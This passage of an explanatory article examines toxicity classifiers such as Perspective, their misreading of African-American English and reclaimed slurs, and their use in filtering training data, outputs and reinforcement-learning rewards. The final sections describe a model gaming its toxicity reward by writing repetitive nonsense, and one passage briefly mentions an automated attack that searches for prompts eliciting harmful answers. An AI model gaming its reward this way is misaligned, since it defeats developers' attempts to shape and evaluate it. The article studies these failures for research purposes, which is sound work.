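| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 29% | 56% |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 24% | 54% |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 41% | 56% |

A low alpha can make disagreement look greater than it is. When annotators assumed a Black author, they wanted to report the n-word in 24% of cases. Two labels drawn at random would differ about 36% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76). An alpha of 0.17 means the observed disagreement was 83% of this, or about 30%. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance.

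The choice of statistic also makes this study hard to compare with *SLAyiNG*. In *SLAyiNG*, Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0 for harm because nearly all the sentences had the same label, even though Gwet's AC1 was 0.66. Unbalanced labels lower alpha in a similar way.

The assumed author made a large difference to the labels. Annotators were more than twice as likely to say they would report a post containing the n-word if the assumed author was an outsider. Perspective, which has no information about the author, scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher for attacks on identity. On average, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by 0.42 when the assumed author was Black and by 0.14 otherwise. Perspective thus scored these posts roughly as members would if outsiders had written all of them.

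The two gaps were almost the same for the f-word, at 0.31 and 0.30. For the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the labels when the author was in the group. All these gaps are rough, because calculating them means treating Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, and because with six annotators, the share who would report a post can change only in steps of one-sixth.

### How much six annotators can show

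The samples are too small to rank the three slurs by agreement. Six annotators form 15 pairs, and each person is in five of them, so replacing one annotator would change a third of the comparisons behind an alpha. Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI, and say the results can't be generalised to the wider communities.

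Several features of the study unrelated to the annotators' views of reclaimed language may have lowered agreement. The annotators received written definitions but no training, and 12% of the answers for the b-word were missing. Some posts were not about people, because "fags" can mean cigarettes in British English and the b-word sometimes referred to a dog. In the pilot for *SLAyiNG*, four of the researchers agreed on harm in 78% of comparisons at first and in 88% after they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Similar discussion and revision might have reduced some of the disagreement in the larger study.

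Still, the alphas were low for every slur and every question. The highest was 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory. The exact values might change with other annotators, but it is fairly safe to conclude that a handful of untrained members who see only the text will not produce consistent labels.

### Two explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that a group has no single correct label for such posts, because its members have different histories with a word and disagree about which uses are acceptable. In interviews after the annotation, a trans person said they did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men. If this explanation is right, a majority vote among members hides a minority view. Recruiting more annotators from the group would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not remove it.

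The other explanation is that members would mostly agree if they knew more about the post. The annotators could not see the author's profile, the earlier messages or the person addressed. Two of them gave opposite labels to a joke about women who "want a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Seeing the rest of the conversation might have settled their disagreement.

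Chance and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they acknowledge that missing context makes the task harder. Their data offer some support for it. The reporting questions specified whether the author belonged to the group, yet no alpha for these questions rose above 0.25. For the n-word, alpha was slightly negative when the author was an outsider. Members who follow consistent but opposite rules can produce a negative alpha. If three of six members would report every use by an outsider and the other three would report none, nine of the 15 pairs would disagree on every post, and alpha would be −0.2.

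But random answers would give an alpha near zero, and with six people, −0.06 is too close to zero to tell fixed rules from guessing. Being told to imagine a Black author also provides much less information than knowing that the author is joking with a friend.

A better test would randomly split a much larger group of members into two halves and have both label the same posts. One half would see only the posts, while the other would also see the conversation and the poster's self-description. Everyone would relabel some of the posts a few weeks later. If missing context is the main cause of disagreement, agreement should be much higher in the half that sees it. If members hold different standards, agreement should stay low in both halves, but each person should mostly repeat their earlier labels. Low agreement and changing labels would suggest that the task is unclear.

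Sap and colleagues' experiment used part of this design by randomly varying what workers knew about the author. This information changed the average label, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each condition. Most of the workers were also outsiders to the dialect they judged.

The answer probably differs from post to post. Context would settle whether "fags" means cigarettes, but it may not settle whether a trans woman and a gay man should feel the same about a joke that uses the f-slur.

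A platform could try to infer each user's race or sexuality to help its classifier interpret slurs correctly, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. The inferred identity would also be wrong for some users, including Black people who don't write in AAE, and the classifier would then misread their posts.

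## Toxicity scores as filters on training data and outputs

A classifier that scores a harmless greeting in African-American English as toxic can also change what a language model learns and writes, if developers use it to filter training data or outputs. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested both kinds of filter in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). The models were tiny by current standards, but the researchers judged the same filters by automatic scores, human ratings and the effect on text about particular groups.

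### DeepMind's filters

The researchers trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents. They then trained three more models on versions of C4 that excluded every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. All four models trained for the same number of steps, so they processed the same amount of text.

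Welbl and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is more advisable for moderation. C4's developers had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities, insults and slurs, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or higher. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, so more than 99% of those it removed scored below 0.5.

The output filter scored each finished continuation with a BERT-based classifier and returned it if its toxicity score was below 0.01. Otherwise the model generated another, up to four in total. If none passed, the system returned the one with the lowest score, so a toxic text could still get through if all four were toxic. The researchers also tried a method called PPLM, which uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation.

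The researchers used a separate classifier to filter outputs so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and grade them. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the later evaluation. The output classifier was not fully independent of Perspective, however. It was a BERT model trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, had released with toxicity labels, so its mistakes may resemble Perspective's.

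### Two measures of a model's toxicity

To compare the models, the researchers used the 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, each 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and Perspective scored them. The benchmark has two measures:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
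- *Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical output. If each continuation independently has a probability p of scoring above 0.5, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^25. A model that exceeds the threshold in one of every hundred continuations would have a toxicity probability of 22%.

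| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Probability of toxicity, harmless prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.47 | 44% | 87% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.40 | 28% | 63% |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.36 | 20% | 56% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.33 | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 0.25 | 5% | 31% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.20 | 1% | 8% |

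The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter, without removing any training documents. But it required up to four attempts per user request.

Some of the high scores came from the benchmark cutting texts off after exactly 20 tokens. This can split a word and leave "ass" at the end, which may be enough for a high score. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with texts of up to 100 tokens that ended in complete sentences. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, but the strictest training filter looked better. It lowered the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts from 37% to 4%.

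### What human raters found

The researchers then asked people to judge the continuations. They took 300 texts for each method, oversampled high-scoring ones, and corrected for this in the averages. At least three of 49 annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the unfiltered model.

The annotators also found the filtered models less toxic, and methods with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings too. The lower scores were therefore not due only to Perspective's errors. Ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt hardly changed.

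High scores became much less reliable after strong filtering, however. Annotators judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. One model with both filters wrote a description of a pale ale with "a hint of spiciness", which scored 0.90. An advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95, and a review of a music app called Idiot B+ scored 0.81.

The base rate partly explains this. A filter that works makes toxic outputs rarer, so a larger share of the remaining flags are wrong, as on a forum with little abuse. A filter based on a similar classifier also removes the toxic texts that such classifiers detect most easily, so the remaining high scores are more likely to be mistakes. With the training filter, output filter and PPLM combined, only three texts in the human study scored 0.75 or higher, too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

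The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 when the researchers added the output filter. But it rose to 0.59 with PPLM alone.

Many of the remaining high scores involved identity terms. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model didn't necessarily write more such texts. If the total number of high-scoring outputs fell to about a seventh, the share containing "gay" would rise this much even if the number containing it stayed the same. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

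Tightening the filters further to reduce the remaining scores would therefore remove both abuse and harmless mentions of minorities. The scores would improve either way, because the benchmark measures count both as toxicity.

### Prompts in African-American English

The researchers also used tweets as prompts, which they sorted with the dialect model from the previous section. The table compares the automatic measure with the average human rating, which runs from 0 (every annotator found the text harmless) to 1 (every annotator found it toxic). Standard errors are in brackets.

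| Model and measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, probability of toxicity | 72% | 59% |
| Training filter at 0.05, probability of toxicity | 22% | 14% |
| No filter, human rating | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Training filter at 0.05, human rating | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Both models' continuations of AAE prompts scored as more toxic on the automatic measure, but the annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects. Welbl and colleagues conclude that this discrepancy shows the limits of automatic evaluation.

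The human study was probably too small to support that conclusion. Taking the worst of 25 continuations enlarges small differences. If all continuations in a dialect had the same chance of scoring above 0.5, the figures in the first row would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations, and those in the second row to 1.0% and 0.6%. The human ratings come from 100 single continuations for each model and dialect, and their standard errors are mostly larger than these differences, so they are compatible both with no gap between the dialects and with a gap as large as the one in the automatic scores. Other studies offer much stronger evidence that classifiers misjudge AAE.

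The annotators also weren't told the dialect of the text, although this information had changed people's judgements in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues thought it was less relevant to machine-written text. They argue that a language model belongs to no community and so can't safely use reclaimed slurs, although they accept that some applications may need a different rule. For example, a novelist may want realistic dialogue between two drag queens. But a rule against reclaimed slurs in outputs doesn't justify removing them from training data, because the model may need to understand users who write them.

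### Which texts became harder to predict

Filtering the training data also affects how well a model predicts text, which researchers measure by the model's loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token as the next one. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. The table shows the loss on web documents with Perspective scores below 0.1, on those scoring 0.5 or more, and on Wikipedia articles.

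| Model | Low-scoring documents | High-scoring documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| No filter, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The mildest filter accounts for more than half of the increase on high-scoring documents and causes almost no increase on low-scoring ones. The strictest filter hurts performance considerably more. On Wikipedia articles, the model trained with it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test that requires keeping track of a long passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

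The filter is partly meant to raise the loss on toxic text, but it also raised the loss unevenly on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds, which should contain little abuse. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about women (3.414) and men (3.412), but after filtering the loss was higher for women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but their loss rose the most.

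The training filters also increased the loss more on AAE tweets than on tweets in white-aligned English, which widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the others, probably because very little of C4 is in AAE. The larger increase for AAE is harder to interpret, because Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others, and some of those tweets may really have been toxic.

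### The same message in two dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, avoided much of this problem by using pairs of tweets with the same content in AAE and white-aligned English, and kept only pairs that were not toxic according to Perspective. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and tried four ways of making its output less toxic:

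- further training on harmless comments;
- PPLM;
- GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model trained on toxicity data;
- an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten attempts.

All four relied on toxicity labels from Civil Comments.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi.

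The ratio of 400 comes from an extreme setting. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison. Training on news comments and testing on tweets probably also caused some of the loss of quality in both dialects. That mismatch alone could explain the larger loss for AAE only if news comments are especially unlike AAE tweets, which is quite possible.

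Crowd workers then compared the modified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but continuations of AAE prompts had lower quality than those of white-aligned prompts. All the modified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. When judging which continuation stayed on topic, workers preferred GeDi's only half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones.

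Xu and colleagues point out that such a system may force speakers of AAE to switch to another dialect to get useful answers. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Users would notice a refusal like that, but they would find it harder to complain about a model that drifts off topic in one dialect, because each user sees only their own conversation.

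### Why average loss can hide a biased filter

Xu and colleagues did not report a separate perplexity for the output filter, because filtering leaves the underlying model's predictions unchanged. But their crowd workers found the filtered continuations worse for AAE prompts too. Welbl and colleagues explain why loss may not reveal such an effect even when researchers calculate it for the whole system, including the filter.

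Suppose the model writes a text x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x). If the filter rejects the text, the model starts again. The system then returns x with probability

p(x) × c(x) ÷ Z

where Z is the average probability of acceptance over everything the model might write. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If the filter accepts every text, however high its toxicity score, with a probability of at least e, the system returns x with a probability of at least e × p(x). For a text of n tokens, taking negative logarithms and dividing by n gives

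increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(e) ÷ n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the loss can rise by at most 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046. That is about a quarter of the increase that DeepMind's strictest training filter caused on low-scoring web documents.

A filter within this limit can still remove nearly all texts about a subject. Suppose a model generates texts of 100 tokens, one in ten of them about women, and a filter accepts only 1% of those texts but all others. The share of returned texts about women falls from one in ten to about one in 900, but the loss on texts about women rises by only 0.045. The increase is small because the loss averages the effect of rejecting a whole text over all its tokens, so the same rejection rate raises the loss less when texts are longer.

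The limit applies only if each text has at least the minimum chance of acceptance. A filter that accepts 99% of all outputs but rejects every one about Islam has no such limit, because the system gives those texts a probability of zero and their loss is infinite. Even a tiny chance of acceptance keeps the loss finite. When Welbl and colleagues simulated output filters with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 that accepted flagged texts once in a hundred million attempts, the estimated loss rose by at most 0.05 for any of the six groups they examined.

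The same concern applies to training filters, because if a model had learned its training data perfectly, removing documents from the data would be equivalent to filtering the model's outputs and training a new model on what remained. A large increase in loss for one group is evidence of harm, but a small increase doesn't show that the filter treats the group fairly. To check for unfair treatment, developers can also count how often the filter rejects harmless texts about each group and in each dialect.

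### Effects on other tasks

Filtering can also reduce a model's usefulness for tasks unrelated to toxicity. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For one set of models, they removed C4 documents that scored above a Perspective threshold, and they tried five thresholds. They tested the models on question-answering datasets about subjects from biology to common sense.

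| Documents removed | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The last row shows results for an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. This filter improved question answering, although some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

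Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse only because they had less training data. But their tests of another filter suggest that what a filter removes matters at least as much as how much it removes. A filter that removed low-quality documents and kept 73% of the data improved question answering by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% made it worse by 2.0%.

High-quality text can also be toxic. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, books had some of the highest quality scores but were the most toxic, since novels contain strong language and sex. Removing all the books made the models' output 6.2% less toxic, but it made the models slightly worse at recognising toxicity and lowered their question-answering score by 2.7%.

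Losing the ability to recognise toxicity is a particular problem for developers who want to use the same model for moderation. In the tests with C4, stricter toxicity filters made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it, even after the researchers had trained them for that task. The inverse filter gave the best results on every identification dataset. DeepMind found a similar pattern when it trained a simple toxicity classifier on its models' internal representations. The classifier's F1 was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one.

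The two studies also show that the same threshold can remove very different amounts of text from different versions of a corpus. In DeepMind's version of C4, 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, but in the version used by Longpre and colleagues, a filter at 0.5 removed 24% of the data. The second version still included the pages with words from the profanity list. Toxic documents are also longer than average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. Perspective may have changed between the studies as well. The papers don't show how much each difference contributed, but a developer who copied a threshold from one study to the other could remove forty times as much text as intended.

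### Filters in published corpora

Toxicity filters were not universal even before these results. Of the 17 well-known language models that Longpre and colleagues list, from BERT to Meta's first LLaMA, only four had a documented toxicity filter. Google's T5 used a word list, its LaMDA used safety classifiers, DeepMind's Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch, and BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model, used a pornography filter. Many others had only a quality filter, although C4's word list also affected the models trained on it.

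Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, was filtered with a hate-speech classifier. According to Veloso and colleagues, the classifier was trained on Jigsaw's Toxic Comments dataset, which consists of comments by Wikipedia editors. Disputes between those editors therefore helped determine which web pages and forum posts later language models could learn from. As the previous section described, this classifier rarely flagged harmless queer slang but missed most of the harmful sentences. Veloso and colleagues counted the flagged slang at a threshold of 0.5, and a different threshold would change how much harmless slang is lost and how much abuse is kept.

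Perspective's closure means that developers who used it to filter training data will need a replacement. If they choose a classifier trained on Jigsaw's public labels, as Dolma's developers did, their filters may make some of the same errors.

Veloso and colleagues also tested how well models trained on 25 different corpora predicted queer slang. All the models did worse on slang from nonbinary and drag communities than on other queer slang, and worse on African-American and Latine terms than on terms without a specified ethnicity. The corpora differed in many ways besides their toxicity filters, so the test can't show how much filtering contributed to these gaps.

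Models that predicted the slang better also tended to show more bias against queer people on a benchmark of stereotypes, though the correlation was weak (−0.34 between prediction error and bias) and could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that corpora with more text about queer people also contain more hostile or uninformed text about them. If so, switching off a toxicity filter would add both queer slang and hostility to a model's training data. When the researchers trained a small model further on their collection of harmless slang, its bias decreased for every queer community in the benchmark. This suggests that adding carefully chosen text can teach a model the slang while reducing its bias.

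### Adding toxic text on purpose

The experiments so far mostly tested models soon after their initial training. Developers now usually give a model further training or instructions before releasing it, and a filter that helps at first could make these later steps less effective. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4. They kept this amount constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

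Li and colleagues reason that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions in its internal state, so it stores several concepts along overlapping directions. Rare concepts tend to overlap most with others. In a toy model with twelve patterns and four dimensions, they found that a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as they added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should have a clearer internal direction for it, and developers could suppress that direction with less damage to everything else.

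Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of the model trained with 25% 4chan posts recognised toxicity more accurately than classifiers trained on the clean model's states, but only by about one percentage point on average. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal state away from the toxic direction as it writes. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

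| Training data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
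| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, as in the earlier experiments, but after steering or DPO it was less toxic. The results for strong steering overstate the benefit, because the loss also rose much more. Weak steering and DPO are fairer comparisons, since the losses are almost equal. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan posts lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

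With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues say that other developers would have to find the best share by experiment. Strong steering also gave some protection against an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful answers. It reduced the attack's success rate from at least 80% to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts.

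Li and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their claim to have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data. They trained each version of a small model only twice, on a tiny fraction of the text that current models use. They also graded the outputs with Perspective, which DeepMind's annotators had found unreliable when it gave high scores to the outputs of heavily filtered models. Their averages don't show whether steering also made the models worse at African American English or at writing about minorities, as PPLM and GeDi did in Xu and colleagues' study.

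The experiment also leaves open how much harm a filter's false positives do. It tested the value of posts from a forum where nearly everything is toxic, whereas the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless, and a model needs to learn from it for a different reason. A developer could measure the effects of false positives and toxic text separately by training three models of the same size: one on the whole corpus, one on the corpus without the documents that a classifier flags, and one on that filtered corpus plus the flagged documents that speakers of the dialect or members of the group had judged harmless. Comparing the second and third models would show the effect of the classifier's mistakes, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of the text that people find toxic.

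## Toxicity scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, adjusting it to write more of whatever earns a high reward, whereas an output filter only chooses among texts that the model has already written. If the reward comes from a toxicity classifier, the classifier's errors can affect every later reply, including replies that no filter threshold would have blocked.

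### The training loop

In each round of training, the model writes a reply to a prompt, a toxicity classifier scores the reply, and a program turns the score into a reward, for example 1 minus the toxicity score. An algorithm then adjusts the model, but not the classifier, so that replies with higher rewards than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one update.

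With this reward alone, the model could end up writing anything that scores low, including gibberish. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model writes a reply y with probability p₀(y) and the current model writes it with probability p(y), the reply earns

reward(y) − b × ln[p(y) ÷ p₀(y)]

The weight b sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. If b is 0.1 and the current model is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. A larger b keeps the model closer to its starting point.

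### The model that earns the most

For each prompt, the average of this quantity is highest when the model writes each reply with probability

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ b) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ b) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward ÷ b) and rescales the results.

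Solving the formula for the reward gives b × ln[p\*(y) ÷ p₀(y)] + b × ln Z. Putting this into the first expression shows that a reply earns b × ln Z − b × ln[p(y) ÷ p\*(y)]. The first term is the same for every model. The average of ln[p(y) ÷ p\*(y)] over the model's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. No model can therefore earn more on average than p\*.

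Suppose two equally harmless replies are equally likely before training, and the classifier scores one 0.1 and the other 0.6. With a reward of 1 minus toxicity, they earn 0.9 and 0.4. At the optimum for b = 0.1, the first reply is exp(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 148, times as likely as the second. At b = 1, it is only 1.6 times as likely. Real training usually stops before this optimum, so these ratios show the direction of training but may overstate its effect.

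Only score differences between replies to the same prompt affect training. If a classifier scored every German reply 0.2 too high, a model that always answered in German would end up the same as it would without the error. Doubling every difference, however, has the same effect as halving b. A developer who replaces Perspective with another classifier and keeps the old b may therefore train with a much stronger or weaker reward.

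### Differences that a threshold ignores

An output filter with a threshold of 0.7 would let both replies through and leave them equally likely. A filter at 0.5 would block the second reply, but it would treat scores of 0.1 and 0.49 alike. When the score is used as a reward, every difference in score affects training, including differences between two texts that any moderator would leave up.

The optimum is the same as the output of a filter that accepts each reply with probability exp(−toxicity ÷ b). At b = 0.1, this filter accepts 37% of the replies that score 0.1 and 0.25% of those that score 0.6.

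A moderate bias in the scores can therefore have a large effect. Suppose one in five of a model's harmless stories about a family features a gay couple, and the classifier scores these stories 0.4 and the rest 0.1. A moderation threshold of 0.5 or higher would flag none of them. But at b = 0.1, the stories with gay couples become about 20 times less likely relative to the others, and their share falls from 20% to 1.2%. At b = 1, their share falls only to 15.6%.

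The bias can be much larger than in this example. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" 0.06 and its AAE equivalent 0.95. If a model were equally likely to write either sentence, training it on those scores at b = 0.1 would make the first about 7,300 times as likely as the second.

Some developers use a reward without an upper limit. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, which several research papers follow, recommends the classifier's raw output for the label "neutral", before it is converted into a probability, because training converged more smoothly with it. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, lowering that score from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the reward by only 0.009. The raw output can keep rising, so the model may continue to increase its reward by making a harmless reply blander.

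### Perspective API as the reward

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used Perspective to train GPT-2 large on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the score of the whole continuation, which could be up to 48 tokens long. In the other, they queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the sentence for the change it made:

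reward for sentence j = score of sentences 1 to j − 1, minus score of sentences 1 to j

For example, suppose a text's toxicity score is 0 before the first sentence, 0.1 after the first, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The rewards for the three sentences are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. The third sentence's reward may be positive only because adding it made the second a smaller share of the text.

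The sentence rewards in this example add up to −0.5, and the reward for the whole text would be +0.5. The two totals always differ by the same amount, because the scores in between cancel out. So if later rewards count in full, both versions have the same optimum, and any bias in Perspective's scores affects it equally. The sentence version has the advantage that the algorithm learns which sentence raised the score, even when the classifier is mistaken. If the second sentence only mentions that the narrator is gay, that sentence still receives the penalty of 0.5.

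The table compares both versions with the original model and two methods that steer GPT-2 as it generates text: GeDi, from the previous section, and DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of models trained on toxic and on harmless text. Toxicity is the highest Perspective score among each prompt's four continuations, averaged over all prompts.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
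|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence version reduced toxicity most and barely affected perplexity, which the researchers measured with the larger GPT-2 XL. The variety of words hardly changed either, so the model was not just repeating a few safe phrases. Both rewards have the same optimum in theory, so the sentence version probably did better by getting closer to that optimum in the available training time.

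However, Perspective provided both the reward and the toxicity results. Wu and colleagues had people evaluate model outputs only in a separate experiment on question answering. The table shows that the training lowered Perspective's scores very effectively, but not how much of the reduction people would have noticed or whether harmless texts about minorities became rarer.

### Text on which nobody tested the classifier

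Wu and colleagues point out that Perspective's training data did not include their model's outputs. A developer could check the classifier on a sample of those outputs before training, but reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so the sample becomes steadily less representative.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in 10,000 replies, and the classifier scores the nonsense 0 and everything else 0.6. A test on 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. At b = 0.1, training raises the share of nonsense to 4%. At b = 0.05, the share rises to 94%, so a classifier error that the test would probably miss would account for nearly all of the model's output.

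In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 model with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and saw this kind of failure when they removed the penalty. The model continued "I see a Black woman with" as "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship", and its continuations of two other prompts ended in strings of the fragments "cour" and "prec". The paper prints only five such examples and doesn't give their rewards. But training optimized only the reward, so the classifier probably scored the repetitions as harmless.

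A penalty limits this drift but can still allow a lot of it. Faal and colleagues adjusted b during training to aim for a KL divergence of 18, raising it when the model had drifted further and lowering it when the model had drifted less. At that divergence, the trained model is about 66 million times as likely as the starting model to produce the texts it writes, as a geometric mean. For a text of 20 tokens, that is a factor of about 2.5 per token. The starting model would almost never have written the whole text, even though each word may be only a slightly unusual choice.

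### A reward trained to recognise identities

Faal and colleagues argued that rewards from classifiers with many false positives for words such as "Muslim" or "Black" would steer a language model away from writing about these groups. To prevent this, they trained a BERT model for the reward on 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, with six tasks at once. The tasks covered detecting toxicity and its subtypes, and recognising whether a comment mentioned a gender, a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation. They hoped that a model that learned to recognise identities separately would be less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity.

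This classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on toxicity, compared with 0.77 for one trained without the other five tasks. But the paper doesn't break these results down by identity, so the improvement could have come entirely from comments that mention no group. The toxicity task also left out about 396,000 comments, 22% of the total, that some raters but fewer than half had found toxic. These comments probably include disputed uses of a word, where a reward applied to dialect or reclaimed slurs most needs to be reliable.

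The researchers then tested the trained language model on BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people and religions. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective, and the perplexity of the continuations.

| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
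| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
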